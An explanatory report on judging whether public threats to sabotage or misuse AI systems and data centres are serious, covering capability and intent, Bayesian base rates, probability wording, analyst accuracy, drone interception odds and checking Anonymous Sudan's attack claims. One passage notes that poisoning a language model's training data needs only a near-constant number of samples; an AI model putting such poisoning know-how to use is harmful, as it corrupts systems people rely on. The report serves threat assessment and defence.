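# Judging whether public threats of sabotage or misuse involving AI systems are serious

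## Public threats involving AI systems and who makes them

A public threat involving an AI system is an open statement that the speaker will damage such a system or use one to hurt people. "AI systems" here means the models behind chatbots and similar tools, and the data centres where companies train and run them. Judging whether such a threat is serious is part of threat assessment, which police forces, intelligence agencies and company security teams do when someone may be about to cause harm and there is little evidence.

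Most threats of this kind seem never to be carried out. CNN reviewed more than 100 American police reports from roughly the past year and found dozens of threats over data centres. World Journal's *抗議數據中心升溫 全國爆數十起暴力恐嚇*, which relayed the review, says the threats rarely led to violence and mentions a shooting at a city councillor's home in Indianapolis as one of the few exceptions. Police still spent hundreds of hours on them. An operator (a company or body that runs an AI system or the data centre it depends on) cannot empty its buildings for every hostile post or safely ignore them all.

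On 30 November 2026, news outlets reported a warning from Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*, he had told CNN that if Washington resumed military action against Iran, Tehran would target the data centres that American companies are building in the Middle East, and the United States would face "the greatest economic crisis of the century". IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* pointed out that he named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack.

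The other threat was an unsigned note at the QTS data centre in Fayetteville, Georgia, whose writer threatened a shooting on the campus. Managers evacuated part of the building, and police searched it and declared it safe. Police had not named a suspect when Fox 5 Atlanta published *Shooting threat forces evacuation at Fayetteville data center*.

Rezaei's identity is public, and so is roughly what his government can do. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* recounts that Iran had already targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates that March. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Iranian government would really give the order, and searching a building will not settle that. In Fayetteville, nothing was publicly known about the writer's means or purpose, but the police had a place to search. Their search could rule out a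 gunman on the campus that day, but not the following week.

### Threats against AI and threats to use it

Sabotage here means deliberate damage to an AI system or to something it depends on, such as its building, power, cooling, chips, networks, training data or staff. Misuse means using an AI system to harm others, for example by having a chatbot help write malicious software. An analyst needs different evidence to judge each kind of threat. The seriousness of a sabotage threat depends largely on whether the speaker can reach the target. People who threaten misuse often already have access to the tool through an ordinary account, so the harder question is how much more damage the tool lets them do.

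The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, collected posts from X and Reddit over the year to July 2026 and found hundreds with threatening language about data centres. Most of the violent ones named infrastructure rather than people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. Such a collection would probably miss most threats to corrupt or misuse a model, so it doesn't show how common those are.

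Some threats don't fit well under either sabotage or misuse. For example, a threat to shoot a councillor who votes for a data centre is not strictly sabotage, because the councillor is not part of an AI system, but the person making it may share a saboteur's aim of preventing the data centre from being built.

### Threats, bluffs and signals

A *public threat* is a statement, made openly, that the speaker will cause harm, either unconditionally or if some condition is met. In August 2025 a man wrote on a South Korean web forum that he would plant a bomb at the headquarters of Nimble Neuron, a game developer. Anyone on the forum could read the post, and another user reported it to the police (Choi, 2025, *Man turns himself in for posting bomb threat against game developer*).

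Some threats are hard to classify as public or private. On 24 November 2026 a man living near Seoul, annoyed by answers from Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, typed into the chat that he would bomb the company's headquarters. Anthropic alerted the FBI, and South Korean police traced the man, searched his home on 2 December and found no explosives. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reported that police were still considering whether a message to a chatbot could support a criminal charge. By the definition above, this was not a public threat, even though it reached the company.

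A *conditional threat* is a threat to act only if the target does, or fails to do, a stated thing. An example is "If you park across my drive again, I'll have you towed." As long as nobody parks there, a neighbour who means it and one who doesn't will behave the same way, so the driver can learn very little from a quiet month about whether the neighbour is serious. Rezaei's warning is also conditional, so the same caution applies.

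*Capability* is the means, access and skill needed to carry out the threat. A lodger who threatens to cut off the water has to be able to reach the stopcock and turn it. *Intent* is the purpose to carry out the threat if its condition is met. The lodger may know where the stopcock is but not intend to turn it, because he would lose his own water too.

A *bluff* is a threat that the person making it does not intend to carry out, even if the condition is met. Parents bluff when they threaten to turn the car round on the way to a holiday they have already paid for. They could turn round at the next exit, but whether a threat is a bluff depends only on intent. Someone who fully means to blow up a data centre but has no idea how is not bluffing, and he is dangerous in a different way because he may learn how.

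A *signal* is a statement or act, truthful or not, meant to change what others believe about the sender's intentions or strength. Someone who puts an alarm box on the front of their house is signalling to burglars, and an empty box may deter some of them just as effectively as a working one.

*Intimidation* is a threat meant to work through fear, whether or not anyone carries it out. "I know which school your children go to" can frighten someone even if the sender does nothing more. Tom's Hardware reported that in August 2026 the city commission of Emporia, Kansas, moved two meetings online and dropped public comment after people threatened its leaders. The messages alone changed how the commission conducted public business, whoever sent them and whatever they wanted.

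A threat can be both a signal and a bluff. A landowner might put up a sign saying "Trespassers will be prosecuted" with no intention of going to court. The sign is a signal because he wants walkers to believe he would sue, and it is a bluff because he wouldn't. If his neighbour puts up the same sign and means it, that sign is also a signal. So a commentator who calls a government's threat "just signalling" leaves open whether the government would carry it out.

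An arrest also doesn't settle whether the speaker meant the threat. Under South Korean law, publicly threatening an unspecified number of people carries up to five years in prison, and police told Choi's newspaper that such a post is a serious crime "even if there is no intention to carry it out". A tactical unit, police and firefighters searched Nimble Neuron's offices for more than four hours at night and found nothing. In another case that week, two people who had threatened to blow up a department store told police it was a prank. There is good reason to punish people for the alarm such threats cause, but the number of arrests therefore doesn't show how many people were going to attack.

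### Who makes the threats

Governments make threats through officials and have by far the most resources to carry them out. Help Net Security reports that about a month after the March attacks, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among possible military targets in the Gulf.

Hacker and extortion groups make money from conditional threats. Typically, a group copies a company's files and threatens to publish them unless the company pays. If the company were an AI developer, the files might include a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. A group that has the files can prove it within minutes by showing a sample, so its capability is easier to check than in most other cases.

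Political extremists often discuss a target without directing a threat at anyone in particular. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, an office near Philadelphia where police forces and federal agencies share intelligence, warned that domestic violent extremists "are likely interested in targeting" AI data centres in the region. The Intercept (2026) reported that the center's analysts admitted in the warning that they lacked specific information about any plans. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they had "medium confidence" in the danger and had relied on news articles, a journal article and open-source federal reports. Users of a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites had also discussed ways of disrupting data centres. This is decent evidence of hostility but only weak evidence that anyone was preparing an attack.

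Lone individuals also make threats. Kalaycı (2026), in *Veri Merkezleri Üzerine Tehditler Küçük Kasabaları Terk Ediyor*, gives the example of Anthony Hinojosa, who commented on a Facebook page in Troy, Illinois, that people should shoot those behind a planned data centre so that nobody would ever build it. Police arrested him for making terrorist threats. He replied that others had misunderstood him and that he was worried about electricity and water. His case is one of about 70 police reports alleging threats, harassment or a planned attack. He urged others to shoot but did not say he would do it himself, which makes the comment a borderline case under the definition of a threat and shows how varied "threat reports" can be.

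An analyst often has to judge a threat without knowing what kind of person made it. In August 2026 the council of Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year ban on new data centres, and within days police told council members of a death threat that the police considered credible. Tom's Hardware reported that it was unclear whether the sender supported or opposed data centres.

Some attackers give their message only when they attack. Days after an Indianapolis councillor spoke up for a data centre, someone fired 13 shots at his home and left a note on the doorstep reading "No Data Centers" (Semafor, *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter*, 2026). Tom's Hardware cites this shooting as proof that the threats are more than idle. It does prove that people are willing to shoot over data centres, but it doesn't show how often a spoken threat leads to an attack, because the note was left during the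 attack itself.

### What is particular to AI targets

Large data centres stand at known addresses and need power lines and cooling water, which are also targets. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories estimate that the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, draws 751 megawatts and holds the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security. Someone who makes a threat and names the right building has therefore shown almost nothing about their capability, since anyone can look up the address.

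Many people threaten or abuse the wrong targets. Leaders of Tyrone Township, Michigan, received messages saying that they should be gutted like pigs, although the township had no data centre in development and had a moratorium in force. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* reports that strangers rang a builder in California at night to abuse him over a data centre when his crew was working on a housing estate. An analyst cannot dismiss such threats just because the data centre does not exist, since the person being threatened is real.

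An operator that loses one site can shift part of its work to others, so losing a building and losing a service are separate harms that need separate estimates. It cannot shift everything. The March attacks in the Gulf caused regional outages, and the most powerful racks of AI chips need liquid cooling, which older data centres cannot provide without rebuilding. Rezaei threatened sites still under construction. Destroying those would cost their owners a great deal of money and cause long delays, but few customers would lose a service they already had.

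Software is much harder to inspect for weaknesses than a building. In April 2026, someone left a note at an Amazon construction site in Manassas, Virginia, claiming that a dozen bombs would go off within half an hour. Police brought in dogs and soon established that the threat was empty. If someone claimed to have planted corrupted examples in a model's training data, the company would have no way to rule it out the same day. Researchers have found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant however large the training set is, according to Help Net Security, so a saboteur would need to control only a tiny fraction of the data.

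AI systems are also general-purpose tools, so harmful use can look like ordinary use. A security engineer testing his employer's network and an intruder preparing to break into it may ask a chatbot identical questions. Anthropic had something to forward to the FBI because the man near Seoul had typed out a threat, but someone who means harm and asks only technical questions leaves no written threat to report.

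### The analyst's three questions

Assessing a threat means asking whether the people making it could carry it out, whether they would, and what the target should do in the meantime. The first question is about capability, which can change. Data Center Frontier's *Foiled Plot to Attack Amazon Reflects Changing Nature of Data Center Threats* describes a man who wrote alarming posts online and went on to plot against Amazon's data centres. A member of the public reported the posts, and FBI agents later caught him with an explosive device that turned out to be inert. An analyst who looked only at what the man owned when he began posting might well have been reassured.

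Nobody can directly observe whether a speaker intends to carry out a threat. Analysts have to infer it from what the speaker stands to gain or lose, what he has done before, and any preparations they can detect.

The target usually has to act before anyone has answered either question. The managers in Fayetteville moved people out of the building without knowing who had written the note, which was reasonable because a partial evacuation is a minor disruption compared with a shooting. A company with a half-built data centre in the Gulf has no comparably easy precaution. It can pay for air defences, slow the work or build somewhere else, and it needs a much better idea of how likely the attack is before making decisions of that size.

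## What it means to call a threat credible

When police in Marshall, Michigan, told council members that a death threat was credible, they could have meant that the sender would probably try to kill someone, or that they had traced the message to a real person with a gun but didn't know what he would do next. Scholars of deterrence, who study how states prevent attacks by threatening to retaliate, would have meant that the council members believed the threat.

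### Believed, likely, or backed by information

In deterrence theory, a threat is credible if its target believes it. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that a government considering an attack weighs how much the punishment would hurt and how likely it seems. The other side's actual plans affect that decision only as far as the attacker can guess them. In September 1939, Hitler expected Britain and France to fight, but he doubted that they would keep fighting once he had defeated Poland, even though Britain was ready for a long war.

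A threat can fail even when everyone believes it. Jervis describes how Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would have to send troops to Cuba if anyone raided American property during the fighting there. Both Cuban factions thought American troops would help their own side, so they began harassing Americans.

Police and company security teams mostly want to know how likely an attack is, whatever the target believes. So the rest of this report uses "credibility" to mean the probability that the speaker would carry out the threat if its condition were met.

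Officials also use "credible" to describe what they know. When they say before a public event that they are aware of no specific and credible threat, they usually mean that nobody has given them a name, place or date that they trust. People can easily confuse a credible threat with a credible source. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the credibility of their sources, but a credible informant may accurately report an empty boast.

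A threat can be believed, likely to be carried out, or supported by specific information without being credible in the other two ways. When a hoax caller empties a school, people believe him, although he has no bomb and the police have no information about him. In 1939 a long war was likely, but people did not believe it would happen. An informant may give the police specific information about a planned attack, including its date and target, even though the company that owns the building finds the story absurd and the plotters have already quarrelled and given up.

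Rezaei's warning about Gulf data centres gave the public no specific details. Their absence is only weak reassurance, because after the March attacks, another attack could be quite likely if Washington resumed military action.

### Capability times intent

Analysts often split the likelihood of an attack into capability and intent. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces this habit to a 1958 article by J. David Singer, which contains the formula "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". People who work in defence now usually shorten it to "threat = capability x intent". Singer was describing the threat a government thinks it faces. Without the words "perception" and "estimated", the formula seems to describe the danger itself, and it is easy to forget that both numbers are still somebody's estimates.

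Because capability and intent are multiplied, the threat is zero if either one is zero. If analysts added them instead, a furious man with no means of attack would still get a fairly high score. Singer, writing about disarmament, proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced capability. As Greenhough points out, the Cold War threat went away because the Soviet Union fell, which removed the intent.

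The formula can give the same score to very different threats. A well-armed government with a 90 per cent chance of being able to attack and a 10 per cent chance of wanting to scores 9 per cent. An enraged amateur with a 10 per cent chance of being able to attack and a 90 per cent chance of wanting to gets the same score. A target might hope to deter the government, but better locks would do more against the amateur.

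Multiplying separate estimates of capability and intent also assumes that the two are unrelated. Suppose 100 people have threatened a data centre, 10 of them can get inside, and 10 really want to damage it. If capability and intent are unrelated, about one person will have both. But if the 10 who want to damage it have all taken cleaning jobs there, all 10 can get inside, and multiplying understates the danger tenfold.

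Intent often leads people to seek capability. The man who plotted against Amazon's data centres posted alarming messages first and tried to get explosives later. Capability can also create intent. A technician who falls out with his employer may think of sabotage because his master key would make it easy, while a colleague without a key only complains.

The correct calculation multiplies the chance that the speaker can act by the chance that he would act *given that he can*. The result also needs a date, since someone with no capability today may have some by next month. A security team that scores both factors from 1 to 5, as many risk charts do, loses the most useful part of Singer's formula, which is that a zero for either factor makes the result zero.

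### A worked example

An analyst has to get the estimates for Singer's formula from elsewhere, and can start with the base rate, the share of comparable past threats that led to an attack. The analyst can then use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to calculate how much each new clue should change the estimate.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, out of 100,000 threats against data centres, 100 are serious, meaning that they lead to an attack, and 99,900 are empty. Someone sends a new threat and correctly mentions that the camera over the north gate has been broken since Tuesday. Half of serious threats contain an accurate detail about security, compared with 2 per cent of empty ones, so such a detail is 25 times more likely in a serious threat. Details like this therefore appear in 50 serious threats and 1,998 empty ones, so the chance that the new threat is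 serious is 50 in 2,048, or about 2.4 per cent.

The figure is low because there were so many empty threats to begin with that even a small share of them outnumbers the serious ones. Many people would expect a much higher figure after a clue like that.

The police then confirm that the sender has been preparing an attack. They would find this in 40 per cent of serious threats and 1 per cent of empty ones, since some people prepare and then lose their nerve. Of the 50 serious threats with an accurate detail, 20 also involve preparation, and so do about 20 of the 1,998 empty ones. The chance is now about 50 per cent. The same calculation is shorter in odds:

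1 to 999 × 25 × 40 = 1,000 to 999

Multiplying 25 by 40 is right only if the clues are independent, meaning that among serious threats, senders who know about the camera are no more likely to have prepared than those who don't, and the same holds among empty threats. This is doubtful, because anyone preparing an attack would probably visit the site and might well notice the camera. Suppose that everyone who prepares also learns a detail like this. The detail then adds nothing once the police know about the preparation. Both clues come with 40 serious threats and 999 empty ones, so the chance that such a threat is serious is 40 in 1,039, or about 3.9 per cent.

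The answer depends just as heavily on the base rate:

| Invented base rate | Accurate detail only | Both clues, independent | Both clues, but the detail adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 91% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 50% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 9% | 0.4% |

Real base rates are hard to find. CNN's review of American police reports found that threats over data centres rarely led to violence, but "rarely" could describe any row of this table. A simple count would also treat threats as empty when police had prevented the attacks. A fair count of conditional threats would include only the cases in which the condition was met. Governments have openly threatened data centres so few times that there is hardly anything to count.

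An analyst who doesn't know the base rate can still try several plausible ones. If they all lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter much which is right. How high the probability must be before a target should act is a separate question, and it depends on how burdensome the precautions are.

### Putting the answer into words

Analysts usually report probabilities in words, which readers often misunderstand. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote their report later said they had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. In a survey published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but not on what "possible" meant, so readers learn very little from a warning of a "possible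 attack".

American and British agencies have tied particular words to ranges of probability. The American terms come from ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the British ones from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). British police use the same scale, according to the College of Policing's *Delivering effective analysis*.

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
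|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
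| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

A 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, and the 50 per cent in the worked example falls into one of them.

For threats, the bottom of both scales is a bigger problem, because most threats are probably very unlikely to lead to an attack. In the worked example, the broken camera raised the probability from 0.1 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Both figures are a "remote chance" on the British scale, so a reader who sees only those words will miss a 24-fold increase. The American scale starts at 1 per cent and has no term for the first figure. For very rare events, something like "about 1 in 40" is more useful. The British government prefers words to numbers because numbers can look more precise than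 the evidence allows, which is reasonable for most other subjects.

Analysts also report how confident they are in a judgement, which is different from how probable they think it is. A gambler who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and one who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent. The first has good evidence, so three tails in a row won't change his mind. The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the information, how carefully analysts have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. In the worked example, an analyst who had guessed the base rate should report low confidence, because a different guess would greatly change the answer.

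ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers confuse the two. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper it prepared in 2019, reported that analysts still confused them too, despite years of revised guidance, and that most seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default. It also argued that the two are not fully separable, since much the same evidence supports both. For example, it would make no sense to write that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then admit to low confidence in that judgment.

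The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center's warning about extremists and data centres used the phrases "likely interested" and "medium confidence". "Likely" referred to the extremists' interest and "medium confidence" to the evidence, so neither gave the probability of an attack. A hurried reader might still take them together to mean a medium-to-high chance of one.

### How accurate analysts are

The best evidence on professional analysts comes from ordinary intelligence work rather than from threats. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and two outside experts worked out what had happened. In 94 per cent of the forecasts, the analysts gave a probability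 above 50 per cent to something that happened or below 50 per cent to something that didn't. Their probabilities differed from the true frequencies by an average of about 13 percentage points. This was mostly because they were too cautious, so events they gave a 75 per cent chance tended to happen more often than that.

These are good results, and leaving out unclear cases doesn't seem to explain them. The researchers excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, but accuracy fell only slightly when they put these back with partial scores. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, drew on 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used words that the researchers could convert into numbers. Like the earlier forecasts, these were accurate but too cautious.

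However, the 94 per cent figure does not apply to threats. The Canadian figures imply that the forecast events happened in either about 40 or about 60 per cent of cases. If only one threat in 1,000 is serious, someone who calls every threat empty will be right 99.9 per cent of the time but miss every serious one. An analyst who correctly classifies 94 per cent of serious threats and 94 per cent of empty ones will catch 94 of the 100 serious threats in every 100,000, but she will also raise 5,994 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of her warnings will be right.

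Correcting the analysts' caution could be dangerous when assessing threats. Mandel and Barnes cut the average error to about 5 percentage points by making the forecasts more extreme, including changing every 10 per cent forecast to zero, but they warned other organisations not to copy this without studying their own forecasts. A security team that rounded every 10 per cent threat down to zero would stop looking at some of the threats it most needs to check.

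Intelligence agencies also use structured methods to try to improve judgement. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed for American intelligence. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. For an anonymous threat, the explanations might be a prank, an attempt to frighten people and a real plan. The analyst rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, adds up only the ratings that count *against* each one, and favours the explanation with the least against it. This is meant to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first guess.

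The scoring in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can go badly wrong. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it. A second explanation has almost no support, but the evidence against it is only mild. ACH favours the second explanation.

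Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this method (ACH) on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, received half a day of ACH training and used the method, while the others worked however they liked. All of them had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues, with the probability of each clue in each tribe. The right answer, according to Bayes' rule, was a tribe with a 46 per cent chance.

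Nine of the 25 ACH users chose that tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. Only 3 of the ACH users took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. This is not surprising, since the method has no step for base rates, but it is a serious weakness for anyone assessing threats. The ACH users were better at setting aside clues that didn't help to tell the tribes apart, but only 5 of the 25 followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation.

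A study of fifty people is too small to rule out a modest benefit from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The task also supplied all four possible answers, and almost everyone considered them all, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. That may be its most useful function when judging threats. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a well-defined puzzle is unlikely to do better with messy real evidence. They are probably right about ACH's scoring, but writing down several explanations before choosing one takes little effort and still seems sensible.

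Later work has not strengthened the case for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) found no bias for ACH to correct, and its participants didn't apply the method properly. The 2018 paper by Mandel and colleagues used the same 50 analysts as the 2019 one, so it isn't a second trial, but it did find that adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts, cut the error by 61 per cent. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports on a two-year tournament with 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, in which training in probability and working in teams that discussed their reasons both predicted better accuracy.

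How much of this applies to threats depends on who is making them. Forecasting whether Iran will attack a Gulf data centre in the next six months is quite similar to the Canadian analysts' work, which included judging whether countries would start wars. But Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", and Rezaei's threat has that form. An unsigned note at a data centre is much further from anything these researchers tested. Nobody knows who wrote it, and the managers may have only minutes to decide whether to evacuate. If they do and nothing happens, they may never find out whether the threat was empty or the evacuation deterred the writer.

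## Capability and how claims of it are checked

An analyst can usually find out more about what a speaker can do than about what he intends, because equipment, skills and earlier attacks leave traces. The speaker's means, access and skill together have to be enough to produce the threatened harm.

Anonymous Sudan, a hacking group active in 2023 and early 2024, had the means, access and skill to carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with so many requests that it cannot answer its real users. The group used rented servers, and it had access because public websites accept requests from anyone. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the American investigation, the group was skilled at getting round the services that filter out such floods and at quickly finding each site's weak points. This was enough to disrupt ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot,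 but stealing the model behind it would have required access to OpenAI's internal networks. Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023) judged it unlikely that the group was breaking into those networks.

An attacker may be able to harm one target but not another. In April 2023 one of the group's leaders privately admitted that he couldn't take Google down and asked another user for help, according to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024). In July the group announced that "we can target anything".

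People can also buy capabilities they lack. Anonymous Sudan rented out its attack tool for as little as $150 a day (Krebs on Security, 2024), so an angry person with no technical skill could have rented it and attacked a website the same day. An analyst who considered only that person's own skills would have underestimated the threat.

### Hitting, interrupting and destroying

When Rezaei said that Iran would target American data centres, he could have meant hitting the buildings, destroying them or interrupting the services that run in them. Each requires a different level of capability.

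After the March attacks, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power, said that the drone strikes on its two Emirati sites had damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). According to Morocco World News, fire crews at one site shut off the mains power and the generators while they fought the blaze, so the emergency response caused some of the interruption. In Bahrain, a drone came down near a third AWS facility and disabled parts of it without hitting it.

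AWS divides its Emirati operation into three zones so that two can carry on if one fails. The drone strikes seriously impaired two of the three. Dennis Murphy, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, wrote in Asia Times that local banks suffered widespread disruption. 404 Media reported that AWS advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. Customers with such backups faced a temporary interruption, while those who kept everything in the Emirates risked losing data permanently.

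Iran has shown that it can hit a data centre, but not that it can hit whichever one it names. Murphy points out that the two it hit in the Emirates may have been targets of opportunity when Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones. Nor has Iran shown that hitting data centres would cause the economic crisis that Rezaei threatened.

### From interception rates to one building

Iran launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles in the war up to 6 May 2026, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman's (2026) analysis for the Middle East Institute. Of these, 253 drones (about 4.9 per cent) and 150 missiles (about 6.8 per cent) made an impact. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible at present".

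An attacker can send more than one drone, though. If each of 20 drones independently has a 4.9 per cent chance of getting through, each has a 95.1 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.951²⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. In general, if each weapon independently gets through with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

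| Number launched | At least one drone gets through | At least one ballistic missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 39% | 51% |
| 20 | 63% | 76% |
| 50 | 92% | 97% |

A defence that stops 95 per cent of drones may not be enough to protect a building that a single drone can put out of service.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. If 20 drones arrive each night, an air-defence battery that works perfectly on 19 nights out of 20 and fails completely on the other lets through 5 per cent of them on average, and the chance that at least one gets through on a given night is also only 5 per cent. A battery that never misses but has just 19 interceptors lets through the same average share, but exactly one drone gets through every night.

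The average may also be wrong for the building in question, because it mixes well-defended places with poorly defended ones. Suppose that an attacker sends 4,500 drones at air bases, where 1 per cent get through, and 500 at ordinary commercial buildings, where 41 per cent do. Overall, 250 of the 5,000 drones get through, which is 5 per cent, far below the rate for commercial buildings. These numbers are invented, but Murphy describes commercial data centres as large, fairly fragile and without air defences of their own. An operator that installed its own defences might do better than the average.

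Iran also spread its fire unevenly. Jalal, in *DATA*, a tally on a personal newsletter, estimates that 35 per cent of all projectiles up to 7 April were fired at the Emirates. Jordan faced only 125 drones and 166 missiles, overwhelmingly aimed at one air base, according to Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states*. A total for the whole war therefore reflects some countries' defences much more than others'.

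Counts of weapons that got past the defences can include some that missed their targets. According to Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, the Emirati defence ministry detected 137 ballistic missiles on the first day of the war and said that the five it had not intercepted all landed in the sea. A drone that defenders shoot down can still do damage. Help Net Security attributes the damage in Bahrain to falling debris from a downed drone, although AWS described a drone strike close to the building.

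Soliman does not name the source of his totals, and other counts differ. Kurdistan24's *Iran Launches Over 7,000 Attacks on Gulf States Since February, Report Says* cites a newspaper's figure of 1,716 missile strikes on Gulf states by early June, fewer than Soliman's figure for a month earlier. He may also be counting missiles fired at other countries. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says it is unclear whether the Gulf governments' figures included interceptions by American forces, but that they likely did because the numbers were so high. If so, the Gulf states could do much worse if American forces were busy elsewhere during a war.

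Past interception rates may not last either. By 30 March the defenders had used at least 2,400 interceptors, close to the Gulf states' known stocks at the start of the war, and Iranian strikes were becoming more effective, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). Rezaei's warning is about another round of fighting, so the relevant numbers are how many interceptors the Gulf states have now and how many drones Iran has left. The 63 per cent figure shows how quickly small chances add up, but it is not a reliable forecast for a particular site.

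### Checking a hacking group's claims

An analyst assessing a hacking group's claim of an attack often has little to go on except the group's own announcement, whereas a drone strike leaves visible damage. Analysts usually check who is speaking, whether any outage matches the claim, whether samples of stolen data are genuine and new, what the group has done before, and what it would gain by exaggerating.

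ChatGPT failed repeatedly on 8 November 2023. That week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that demand for the company's new services had exceeded its expectations, according to The Stack. Anonymous Sudan announced on Telegram, a messaging service, that it had attacked ChatGPT and would force OpenAI to admit it. That evening OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) reported abnormal traffic "reflective of a DDoS attack", without naming an attacker. The group's claim of responsibility proved little, because everyone could see that ChatGPT was down. The group also correctly stated the cause, apparently before OpenAI did, which was better evidence, though a bystander could have guessed it.

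Anonymous Sudan often posted links to Check Host, a service that tests whether a website is responding. Such a link can show that a site is down, but not why. On 5 March 2024, the group posted a screenshot showing that Facebook was down, along with claims that it had attacked other companies. In an *Affidavit* sworn later that month, FBI agent Elliott Peterson said he had heard through a third party that Facebook's problem was internal.

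Peterson could check far more than most analysts can. Posing as a customer, he arranged for a witness to buy access to the group's attack tool for $600, and then tested it. When he later examined the group's server, he found his own test attacks in its records, which confirmed that the records were accurate. He could then match other entries to attacks the group had claimed in public. The records showed more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. Peterson had still not confirmed any damage at many of the companies the group said it had attacked.

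Peterson also saw what looked like a live demonstration. While he was interviewing the brother of the man he believed ran the group, the group announced that an attack on the United Arab Emirates had started. Peterson got the brother to phone the suspect. The brother reported that the attack had stopped, and the group's post disappeared. Stopping an attack on request is good evidence of control, but Peterson had not verified that this attack took place.

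In October 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against the two Sudanese brothers. The indictment lists the November attack on OpenAI and another, in January 2024, on a website for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. These are allegations, not court findings, but Peterson says the younger brother admitted helping to run the group.

Even a group with a record of real attacks can make a doubtful claim. In December 2023 Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for another ChatGPT outage, which lasted about 40 minutes. The group said it would continue until OpenAI dismissed a senior employee who had posted in support of Israel and changed what the group called the chatbot's dehumanising views of Palestinians. OpenAI did not comment to Axios, and this attack is not in the indictment's list of attacks on American companies. The November attack makes the claim plausible, but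 the outage could also have been an ordinary technical failure.

Analysts also need to check the victim's account, because a company may prefer to blame a technical fault. In June 2023 the group accused Microsoft of doing this. Microsoft employees later told Peterson that the attacks had cost the company millions of dollars.

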